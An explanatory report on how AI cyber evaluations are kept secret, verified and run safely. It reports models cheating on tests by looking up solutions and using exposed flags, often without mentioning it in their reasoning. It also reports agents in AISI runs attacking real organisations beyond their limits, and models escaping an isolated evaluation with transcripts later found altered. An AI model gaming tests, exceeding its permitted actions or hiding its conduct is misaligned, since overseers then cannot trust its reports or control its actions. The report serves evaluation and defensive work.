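An evaluator that wants to keep its tasks private can ask a second institute to run them. AISI and CAISI did something close to this when they assessed Kimi K3 together on The Last Ones. A second team may notice errors in how the first ran the test or interpreted the results. But if it receives a finished copy of the range, it also receives any faults the range has, such as a misconfigured router. A joint assessment also produces only one set of figures, so outsiders cannot see how closely the two teams would have agreed if they had worked separately. There seems to be no published case of two institutes separately testing the same model on the same closed range.

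The evaluator could also offer vetted access, letting selected outsiders inspect the tasks or run them under an agreement. The outsiders could check whether the tasks match the published description and whether they measure what the evaluator claims. The public would have to trust the people selected, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

The nearest example comes from outside cybersecurity. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests abstract reasoning, has a "semi-private" set of puzzles that a few other organisations may have seen. CAISI tested several models on these puzzles, and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, Claude Opus 4.6 63% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%. CAISI averages the results differently from the foundation, so its figures cannot directly confirm the official scores. An agreement on vetted access would need to cover the scoring method as well as the tasks.

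The evaluator could also release its transcripts, which can reveal reasons for failure, other than a lack of skill, that scores alone don't show. In the 2025 exercise, staff from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU's AI Office analysed transcripts. Seah and colleagues report that the models ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Model F also gave up in about 40% of its failed baseline runs, compared with under 10% for Model E.

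Transcripts cannot show that the evaluator released every run or that nobody edited the record. They are also long, so the institutes used language models to search them, and Seah and colleagues acknowledge that this misses problems and raises false alarms. Publishing a transcript of a successful attack on a closed range would give away the solution, but the evaluator could still show the transcript to a second institute or a vetted expert.

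### Committing to the tasks in advance

A cryptographic hash lets an evaluator prove later which tasks it used without revealing them now. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the contents. An evaluator could publish the hash of its task set before testing a model and show the tasks to an auditor afterwards. The auditor would recalculate the hash and check that it matched the published one.

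A match proves only that the evaluator did not change the tasks after publishing the hash, not that the tasks are good, that the runs took place or that the reported scores are correct. A hash of all Zero Energy's files would have covered the faulty router settings without revealing the fault, but an auditor could later have used it to confirm AISI's account of the error.

The evaluator also has to commit to more than the tasks. Otherwise, it could publish hashes for ten task sets and later report only the one with the most convenient result, or decide after the test what score counts as dangerous. To prevent this, it would have to include the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the threshold in the hashed file, and account for every hash it publishes.

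Anthropic already keeps a public ledger of hashes for software flaws that its models have found and that it has reported or plans to report to the software's maintainers. When it publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can check them against the ledger. A match proves that Anthropic had written up the finding by a certain date, but the ledger doesn't commit the company to a set of test tasks.

*PRML*, a small project seeking funding, applies the idea to evaluations. Before a run, the evaluator writes nine facts into a file, including the dataset, the measure of success and the passing threshold. The project then hashes the file and has an independent service record the time. Its developer says that no widely adopted tool for this exists yet. No government institute appears to have published a hash of a closed cyber task set. Publishing one would take almost no effort, and it would have let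 CAISI prove its claim that it chose benchmarks in advance.

### Testing inside secure hardware

The evaluator wants to keep its tasks secret and the developer wants to keep its model's weights secret, and hashes do not help with this. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see the tasks, but running it on the evaluator's machines means the developer has to hand over the weights. Evaluators usually rely on contracts and on promises not to keep records.

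A secure enclave can hide both. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use one for a test:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of that software, called an attestation, and each party compares it with the hash it expects.
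3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the tasks, both over encrypted connections.
4. Each party approves the other's code, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Approving the other party's code is difficult when that code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose that each side hide only the sensitive parts of its code, while the software restricts those parts to functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can be sure the hidden code cannot leak the tasks without reading it.

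In the first trial, AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested the old public model GPT-2 on public biology questions (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, 2025). In August 2026, Google announced a trial with a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and private tasks. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it the world's first of its kind. The tasks came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They included requests for help with cyberattacks, but tested whether the model would give harmful answers, not whether it could carry out an attack. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

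If the hardware works as intended, an attestation proves which software ran and that neither side could see the other's secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could also prove that the evaluator tested the relevant model. None of this shows that the tasks are valid or that the evaluator got the best performance out of the model.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial also fell short of its own design. Google's model depended on proprietary code that the evaluators could not fully inspect or restrict to the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild some of the system software to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave keeps data private only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together against the user. In this trial, the cloud provider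 was also the model's developer, the party from which the evaluators most wanted to hide their tasks. They therefore still had to trust Google considerably, though less than if they had sent it the prompts directly.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. An earlier prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran on ordinary processors and cost 21.7 times as much as running the same tests on graphics chips. Trask and colleagues used a graphics chip with built-in encryption and put the extra computing at under 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

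Isaac and colleagues suggest that the method would be particularly useful for sensitive cybersecurity tests, but nobody appears to have tried it on a cyber range. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one graphics chip and only had to answer prompts. The largest models need many chips, and the evaluator would have to protect all of them and the connections between them. A range like The Last Ones also adds about 20 target machines that the model must reach over a network, but an enclave is safe largely because it restricts what the software inside can connect to. For now, an institute that tests a closed-weight model on a private range has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep or train on data the model receives there.

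## How published tasks lose their value as tests

After an evaluator publishes a task, later models' scores on it may reflect something other than attack skill. The solution may have been in a model's training data, the model may look it up during the test, or the developer may have trained the model on many similar tasks. Even if none of this happens, the task becomes useless for comparing strong models once they can all solve it.

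Keeping tasks private only partly protects their value as tests. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which information about the answers can reach a model, and a private test set blocks only one of them, the copying of test items into training data. If an evaluator builds a private task around a publicly documented flaw, for example, a description of the flaw may have reached the model even if the task itself has not.

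### Solutions in the training data

The effect of contamination on a score depends on how many tasks the model has memorised and how good it is at the rest. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the tasks and solves the others at its true success rate *p*, its observed success rate is:

*m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

If a model has memorised 20% of the tasks (*m*) and could solve 30% of all the tasks without memorisation (*p*), it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, which is 14 points too high. This assumes the memorised tasks are of typical difficulty. The score would be 30% if the model could have solved all the memorised tasks anyway, and 50% if it could have solved none of them.

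Contamination makes models look more capable than they are, but its effect on rankings depends on whether the models have memorised the same share of the tasks. If two models with true success rates of 30% and 60% have each memorised 20% of the tasks, they score 44% and 68%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. If only the weaker model has memorised any, its 44% would put it ahead of an uncontaminated model with a true rate of 40%. Contamination can also inflate estimates of progress, because newer models have usually had more opportunity to read the solutions. If the memorised share rose from 0 to 20% across a series of models with a constant true rate of 30%, their scores would rise by 14 points.

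Outsiders can rarely measure *m*, especially for closed-weight models. Developers can search their own training data for test material, but they will not find all of it. *MiST* (2026), which describes a model trained for cybersecurity, compared its source material with 27,201 passages from benchmarks and removed records that matched. It acknowledges that paraphrased solutions may remain. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a fairly small model on reworded test questions raised its score to GPT-4's level.

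*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of competition tasks from 2017 to 2023, and on new tasks in five live competitions in 2025. Given three attempts per task, the models solved 14.4% of the published tasks on average and 6.3% of the new ones. If the two sets were equally difficult, memorising about 9% of the published tasks would be enough to produce this gap. But Lee and colleagues had only a rough measure of difficulty and could not separate its effect from that of contamination.

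Two of the models were also told not to use prior knowledge of the published tasks. The number solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, which is suggestive but could be due to chance. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge they were allowed to use.

The three models ranked in the same order on old and new tasks. However, each combination of model and scaffold solved only 9 to 17 of the new tasks, too few to show that contamination does not change rankings.

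### Memorised answers and memorised routes

Evaluators can stop a model from reciting a memorised flag by generating a new one for every attempt. The model then has to obtain the flag from the target. But if its training data included a published solution, it may still have memorised which page contains the flaw, the type of flaw and the steps to exploit it. It can then repeat those steps to collect the new flag.

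*AgentCyberRange* gives some idea of how much this could matter. The benchmark uses random strings, yet telling GPT-5.5 which pages had flaws doubled its score. A model that remembered those pages from its training data would have much the same advantage. It would still have to carry out the attack, so its score would be reasonable evidence that it can exploit known flaws, but would exaggerate its ability to find flaws.

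### Looking up answers during a test

An agent with internet access may be able to look up a published task's solution instead of remembering it. When CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations, it found that agents had solved Cybench tasks by finding published solutions online. GPT-5 had done this three times and OpenAI's o3 once. CAISI also found that one flag had accidentally been left in a configuration file that agents could read. According to NIST, agents cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records.

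Later tests with newer models found far more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) gave 22 models web search tools and 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. With no rules against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Cheating passes therefore made up about 15% of all attempts, compared with CAISI's 0.3%. CAISI counted only cases where cheating produced the solution, while *Every Model Cheats* counted any pass with signs of cheating. CAISI had not told its agents not to look up Cybench solutions, so stricter rules do not explain its lower figure.

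Kouremetis and colleagues, who work for the security company dreadnode, recommend counting only clean passes, which lowers the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%. But this probably underestimates the models, because a model that took a shortcut may have been able to solve the task properly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks when there were no rules, but only 8 of them cleanly. When told not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly. With the strictest instructions, the 22 models averaged 34.4% clean passes, so cheating had probably inflated the original score by about 7 points rather than 15.

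Models can also get undeserved credit because tasks are badly designed. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined 1,056 flags that six models had recovered from four public benchmarks. The models obtained 72.9% of the flags by carrying out an attack. Human reviewers confirmed that the models had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, without a visible attack, and the remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source, while 151 were exposed in the task environment. Counting only flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the ranking considerably. Publishing the benchmarks let outsiders find the exposed flags, a flaw that secrecy would not have fixed.

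CAISI's experience with CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web software, supports this. CAISI used a non-public version containing both public and private tasks. In at least 4.8% of the records, agents succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The developers of the public version later closed several loopholes. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang reports that one correction affected nine tasks and reduced agents' success rates by up to 32.5%. CAISI planned to adopt the corrections in its own version.

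### Cheating in AISI's closed tests

In July 2026, AISI studied how often models tried to cheat in its own cyber tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. An AI monitor examined the transcripts and found attempts by all five models. AISI shows the rates in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that each model made 475 runs. The Decoder gives the count for GPT-5.4, and the other counts can be calculated from the percentages.

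| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of 475 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the way developers train a model strongly influences how often it tries.

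These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not show how much cheating raised scores. If every detected attempt had turned a failure into a success, cheating would have added 14 points to GPT-5.4's score and 8 to Mythos Preview's. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Readers have to trust this review because they cannot see the transcripts.

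Evaluators need to review what the models did, not just ask them. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

### Training on similar tasks

A developer can raise a model's score on a test without training it on any of the test's tasks. Developers train models on the large archives of exercises and worked solutions from security competitions. CTF-Dojo, a project described in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, turned public competition material into 658 exercises. It trained agents on 486 successful attempts and improved their results by up to 11.6 percentage points. The project checked only that each attempt had produced the right flag, so the agents may have learned shortcuts from some of them.

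*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that training and test tasks may come from the same competitions, and calls for standard ways to keep them apart. Even if no test task appears in the training data, a model that has practised on hundreds of competition exercises will probably do well on a private exercise of the same kind.

Practice on competition exercises is a legitimate way for a model to get better at solving them. But it could raise the model's score much more than its ability to attack a company, which would make the score misleading to an evaluator who wants to measure that ability.

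Developers can also fit a model to a test by using the test often. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which trained a set of models for cybersecurity, selected 200 representative tasks from the 1,507 in CyberGym to test them regularly during development. If a developer repeatedly keeps the version with the best score, some of the improvement may be specific to those tasks. The same could happen with a closed test if a developer received its results often enough.

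### When every strong model passes

Contamination and saturation can both produce scores near 100%, so they are easy to confuse, but a saturated test may still measure skill well. A 93% success rate on Cybench's 40 tasks leaves about three failures per run, so even a much better model could gain only about three tasks. The score can still be evidence of a model's ability, since a model that legitimately solves every task can solve tasks of that kind.

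Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study in which success rates on competition-style tasks rose from 6% to over 75% in twenty months. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 93% on CVE-Bench and 83.6% on CyberGym by August 2026. On ExploitGym, the model reached only 25% with two hours per task and 35% with six. Tests that require a complete exploit have therefore kept their value longer than easier ones, even though they are just as public.

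Closed tests saturate too. AISI's Cooling Tower range was unsolved in April 2026 but solved by May, when few tasks in AISI's private short suite were still difficult for the strongest models. Even Zero Energy, which was new, did not separate the two Astra models by success rate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested their agent on non-public ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government exercises. Without an AI defender, the agent took over the whole network in every scenario they tried. The researchers work for that company and for a developer of security AI, and they propose AI defenders as the solution, so they have some interest in the finding, but AISI's results also show closed tests saturating.

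### How a closed test can reach a developer

Government evaluators may also expose their tasks by using them, because a developer that hosts the model being tested can see the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer's servers also receive a complete working solution. Tasks kept secret from the public may therefore be known to the company whose next model the government will test.

No government appears to have reported a developer training on its cyber tasks, but such training would be hard to detect from outside. Evaluators can keep tasks from the developer of an open-weight model by running the model themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, using rented cloud hardware instead of DeepSeek's service. Developers that host their own models can see the tasks on their servers. If one kept the tasks and trained on them, its later models would have an unfair lead in comparisons with open-weight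 ones.

### Testing offline and stating the rules

Cutting off internet access is the most direct way to stop a model from looking up published solutions. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of their scaffolds, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and they found 71 attempts to use published answers or solutions. But working offline would also remove tools and documentation that a real attacker could use.

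CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes running coding tests fully offline but letting agents in cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. AISI also tightened internet access to its evaluations in autumn 2026. Neither measure removes solutions that the model has memorised.

Clear instructions not to cheat take less effort and work surprisingly well. In tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, attempted cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 18.6% with a simple prohibition and 8.5% with a detailed warning. Because some models still cheated, evaluators also need to check transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that combines scores from several AI reviewers for each transcript. The reviewers made fewer mistakes when they knew the intended solution. Publishing solutions would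 help outsiders check transcripts the same way, but it would also contaminate the tasks, so CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could share solutions only on request.

Transcript review depends on intact transcripts. Angulo and colleagues report that models escaped from the isolated environment of an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026, and that investigators found the transcripts had been altered. They therefore recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately.

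### Private subsets

An evaluator can publish most of a test and keep a comparable part private, as *3CB* does. A gap between the two scores is a useful warning of contamination only if the private part is large. Suppose contamination raises a model's score from 30% on private tasks to 44% on public ones. With one attempt per task, each part would need about 180 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than four times as many tasks as Cybench has and nearly twice as many as AISI's short suite. Repeated attempts would reduce the number needed somewhat, but would not make up for having very few tasks.

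The public and private parts also have to measure the same skill. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, and 16 points below it on PortBench, a private one. Contamination could explain why the gap was larger on PortBench, but so could the tasks, since SWE-bench Verified involves repairing software and PortBench involves translating it into another programming language. Large gaps can also appear on public tests, as on CTF-Archive, where DeepSeek's estimated score was 14 points lower.

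*PentestEval* (2025) offers a way to check for contamination without private tasks. It compares a model's results on two groups of flaws: those made public before its training data ended, and those made public later or never disclosed. If the model does much better on the earlier flaws, its training data may have described them, though they may also be easier.

### New and generated tasks

Newly written tasks cannot be in the training data of existing models, but they may still be too easy. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a set of new tasks in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-6 Astra completed every part of 149 of the 181 instances that the evaluators could grade, or 82.3%. They could not grade another 81, often because the model had refused for safety reasons. The benchmark already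 had limited room to measure stronger models, even though it was new and had no known contamination.

Evaluators can also generate variations of existing tasks. *Capture the Flags* (2026) presents Evolve-CTF, a tool that changes a challenge's code while preserving the flaw and its exploit. If a model solves the original but fails the variations, it may have memorised the original solution instead of working out the exploit. But the changes also make the code more complicated, so a lower score doesn't prove memorisation. And because the exploit stays the same, a model that has memorised the general approach may still have an advantage.

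The researchers found only 21 existing challenges that strong models could already solve reliably, and had to drop some because the tool could not process their files or the supplied solutions could not be used to check the variations. A generator can produce many tasks from a small set, as RangeFactory does with networks, but if it is published, developers can also use it to produce training material. An evaluator could publish the generator and keep the next test's tasks private. This would prevent models from memorising those tasks, but developers could still train them on similar ones.

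### Live competitions

Live competitions regularly supply new tasks whose solutions are not yet online. Lee and colleagues built software that enters several agents through one team account. It keeps their progress separate and sends only the first correct answer to the organisers, so the agents do not fill the scoreboard. Anyone can inspect the tasks that the organisers publish after the competition, so tasks can be secret at first and open later.

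The main weakness of live competitions is that nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues could not run enough attempts to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Competitions also vary in difficulty, so a higher score next year may only mean that the tasks were easier. Evaluators could correct for this by entering an older model with the new ones each time, as long as its developer still offers it. Live competitions are therefore better for ranking current models than for measuring how capabilities grow over time. They also consist mostly of short exercises, so they are a poor replacement for a cyber range.

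### Retiring tests and then publishing them

Evaluators could keep a test private while it is useful and publish it once they have a replacement. Outsiders could then check old results, look for faults such as exposed flags, and reuse the engineering work. The corrections to CVE-Bench suggest that these checks would be worthwhile. Publication would come too late to influence decisions based on the original result, but it could change how much people trust the evaluator's next result.

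Saturation alone is not a good reason to retire a test. The Last Ones range is now too easy to distinguish the strongest models from each other, but in July 2026 it still distinguished Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2 and from the American models. Publishing it would let a university repeat the tests of both open-weight models, but would make later models' scores harder to interpret. AISI could delay publication until open-weight models also complete the range reliably. To keep measuring how much models improve, AISI would also need to keep some older tasks private and run them alongside each new set, as it already does with 70 of its 96 short tasks.

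## What a published environment gives attackers, and the risk of running one

Anyone who downloads a published test can use it to measure models or to prepare real attacks. How much it helps an attacker depends mainly on whether the vulnerabilities in it also exist in systems people use, and whether the attacker could have learned about them elsewhere.

### What each part is worth to an attacker

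The table lists what an evaluator might publish, from the least harmful to the most.

| What the evaluator publishes | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| A description of the tasks, with scores | An idea of what current models can do |
| A target with publicly known or planted flaws | A ready-made place to practise |
| An automatic verifier | Little for a person, but a way to train a model |
| Worked solutions to known flaws | An attack that works on anyone who has not installed the fix |
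| Flaws that the vendor does not know about | A way into real systems that no update blocks |

Attackers can already look up known flaws, so publishing a target that contains them mainly saves attackers the work of setting up a practice machine. A worked solution helps them more, because public descriptions of a flaw often leave out the program needed to exploit it, and that program can still work against the many organisations that are slow to install updates. An undisclosed flaw is the most dangerous thing to publish, but the danger fades once the vendor has released a fix and users have installed it.

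The verifier's usefulness to attackers is the hardest to judge. A person attacking a machine can usually see whether the attack worked, so a program that confirms it adds almost nothing. The verifier is much more useful to someone training a model to attack, and it remains useful after vendors have fixed the flaws.

### The undisclosed flaws in AgentCyberRange

Of the 110 web flaws in *AgentCyberRange*, 92 give attackers little help because they were already public or exist only in copies of the software that the designers altered. The other 18 were undisclosed flaws in six real applications, including three in WordPress.

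The Fudan group reported the undisclosed flaws to the software's developers before adding them to the dataset. In some cases it waited until the developers had fixed a flaw and then counted it as known. The group says no exploit material for these fixed flaws is public, so they can still be used to test whether a model can work from limited information.

The 18 flaws that the group still counts as undisclosed are more troubling. The ethics statement says the group told developers about them but does not say the developers had fixed them, and the group describes its public dataset as complete. The easier versions of the web tasks also name the pages that contain flaws and the type of each flaw. If the published files include these hints for the 18, an attacker could use them to find flaws in software that may not have been patched.

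Withholding the 18 flaws until developers had fixed them would have weakened the benchmark only slightly, since 92 would have remained. It would also have protected the 18 from contamination, keeping them useful for testing whether a model can find new flaws.

Agents running the benchmark can also find undisclosed flaws, as GPT-5.5 did in ComfyUI, a project with more than 115,000 GitHub stars. The ethics statement covers flaws that the group included in the dataset, but not those that agents find during a test. A team that runs the benchmark may therefore end up with transcripts that contain working attacks on current software. It should check the transcripts and warn the software's developers before publishing them.

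Two other benchmarks largely avoid this problem through their choice of flaws. *ExploitBench* uses only flaws that V8's developers have already fixed. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, 2025) introduced Random-Crypto, which uses a program to generate cryptography exercises. These exercises do not reveal a flaw in any particular product, so releasing them puts no vendor's customers at risk. But Muzsai built Random-Crypto for training as well as testing, and released the training code with it.

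### How a test becomes training material

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring attempts. Muzsai points out that this requires a large supply of tasks that a program can check, which cybersecurity has lacked. An open environment with an automatic verifier provides some of these tasks.

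Muzsai used a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. In its usual form, an attempt with score *r* receives the weight

(*r* − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The success gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training moves the model towards the successful attempt. If all eight fail, there is no difference in score to learn from. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would fail all eight about 92% of the time.

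Partial credit makes a test more useful for training models. The milestones that let *ExploitBench* rank weak models could also show which of a model's failed attempts during training came closest to succeeding. An evaluator therefore cannot easily design a test that measures weak models well but is useless for training them.

A verifier can also select examples for a model to imitate. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained open-weight Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters this way, then tested them on 323 tasks from three public benchmarks, including Cybench. These models are small enough for a university or a modest criminal group to train.

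AgentCyberRange is less useful as training material than its realism suggests, because it has only eight networks and an attempt at one can last two hours. Generators are a bigger concern, since Random-Crypto can keep producing new exercises and RangeFactory can keep producing new networks. An evaluator worried that its environments will be used for training should be more reluctant to publish a generator with its verifier than a single fixed range.

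Keeping environments private would not prevent this training, though. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models for the same kind of exercise without running any environment. Large developers can also build their own environments. An open environment probably most helps groups that have a model and some computing power but cannot build good tasks.

These studies provide only partial evidence about marginal harm, the harm that publication adds beyond what attackers could do anyway. They show that training can raise scores on short exercises. To measure how much an open environment contributes, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on public material that includes the environment and another on the same material without it, then compare the two. That would measure attack skill only in a test, so researchers would still need evidence from real attacks to estimate the damage.

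### What secrecy costs

The main argument for publishing a test environment is that attackers gain little, while defenders gain a test that most of them could not build. This is convincing for known and planted flaws. Experienced attackers can already set up vulnerable software, but a hospital's security team may not have six experts available to design test networks. Defenders can also learn from agents' failures. For example, a company could use AgentCyberRange to check whether its own monitoring would notice the decoys and log warnings that agents set off. The argument does not work for undisclosed flaws, because publishing one helps every attacker while only the vendor can fix it.

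Smaller countries gain too, since few can afford an institute like AISI. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. Even that funding did not guarantee access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in September 2026 no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. After AISI regained access to the latest models, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

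An open range cannot restore access to a closed-weight model with its safeguards removed. But a country with no agreements could run the range on an open-weight model the day the model is released, without waiting for a larger government to decide what to share.

That wait can be long. The US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the restriction may have applied mainly to American models, where warnings matter most because those models are the strongest. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear political pressure on its findings. A government would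 find it much harder to suppress results that several universities can produce than to suppress its own report.

However, secrecy delays warnings only when it extends to the results. AISI published its findings on Zero Energy within three weeks of testing GPT-6.2 Astra and kept the range private. If governments reliably did the same, the argument about delayed warnings would be weaker, though outsiders would still have to take the results on trust.

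### Staged release and vetted access

An evaluator could publish the environment in stages, first releasing the description, the scoring code and the targets with known flaws, then adding each undisclosed flaw after the vendor has fixed it and users have had time to update. It could also publish a hash of the withheld tasks on the first day, so that others can check later that the tasks were not changed.

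Staged release works well for flaws because they can be published once the vendor has issued an update. It works less well for verifiers, which remain just as useful for training after the update, and for worked solutions. A solution becomes less dangerous as people update, but some never do, and publishing it spoils the task as a test. Sharing solutions on request is probably better, since most people who run a benchmark don't need them.

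Sharing on request is a form of vetted access, which can limit misuse while letting outsiders check results. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on how to give outside evaluators secure access to frontier models, and produced a matrix of access types and their risks. Evaluators could classify access to test environments in a similar way. A researcher who wants to check the scoring needs the verifier and some transcripts, while one who wants to test a new model needs the whole range but not the solutions.

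It is difficult to decide whom to trust with the files. A British or American institute might well refuse a Chinese university, yet Fudan University built the most realistic open ranges so far. Smaller states could again have to ask permission, this time to use the test rather than the model. A recipient can also leak the files, and nobody can recall them.

An evaluator could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the range on its own servers and letting approved teams connect their agents to it. It could log every attempt and withdraw access from anyone who misused it. But it would have to pay for the servers, and outsiders could not inspect the machines as freely as they could their own copy. These restrictions seem hard to justify for a range that contains only known and planted flaws, but they make more sense for one as hard to replace as Zero Energy.

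### When agents act outside the test

Running a test can also cause harm, whether or not the environment is public. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

The evaluation tested seven models on two ranges. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21%), and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way in another test.

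The agents did not break out of AISI's isolated machines. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could only solve the task by going beyond its limits. That mistake does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents went beyond their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

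The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. Monitoring the agents' actions during the test might have avoided most of the three-day delay.

During the pause in its highest-risk cyber evaluations, AISI made three changes with help from the NCSC. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which was previously standard in its cyber ranges, and network controls are tighter. Monitors watch runs live and can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also designs its tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. When it resumed most of its evaluations in October, AISI said the security work was not finished.

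Both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline, so a test can still be useful without internet access. But cutting off access makes the result more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it.

Other evaluators had similar trouble. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that some of the company's test environments had internet access by mistake, which led some models to attack real systems. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI has since said it will review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run.

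### Whether a small team could meet the standard

A university group that downloads an open range has no security department like AISI's, but it can follow a published standard. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents, which three US agencies issued on 16 October 2026. The practices cover much of what AISI changed and add requirements for outside review and incident handling.

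| Safeguard | Could a small team running AgentCyberRange provide it? |
|---|---|
| Block all connections except those on an approved list | Yes. The attack tools come with the range, so the agent needs to reach only the targets and the model |
| Use disposable machines | Largely. The toolchain starts a new container and a fresh target for each attempt |
| Watch runs live and stop them if necessary | Partly. The toolchain records the agent's exchanges with the model, but the team would have to add a monitor and someone to respond |
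| Check that every task has a permitted solution | Yes, with help from other users, who can report broken tasks |
| Have people and AI systems attack the controls before use | Only if it has security experts |
| Bring in outside auditors | Probably not without funding |

Restricting network access is the most important safeguard and one of the easiest to put in place. A team testing an open-weight model on its own hardware can disconnect the whole system from the internet. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the team needs to allow only the connection to those servers. The Fudan group ran all its tests locally and restricted the agents to the benchmark's targets.

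Irregular's experience shows that even specialists can leave a connection open by accident, so a team should test whether the agent's machine can reach outside networks before every series of runs. The US guidance also suggests placing canaries, markers that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it should not be. Containers share the core of the operating system with the host machine, and some models can now exploit flaws in that core, so a team would be safer putting the entire range inside a separate virtual machine.

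Live monitoring is harder to provide. Each attempt in AgentCyberRange lasts at most two hours, so one person could supervise a few at a time. Allowing runs as long as those on Zero Energy would require people on call overnight, or an automatic monitor that the team trusted to stop a run by itself.

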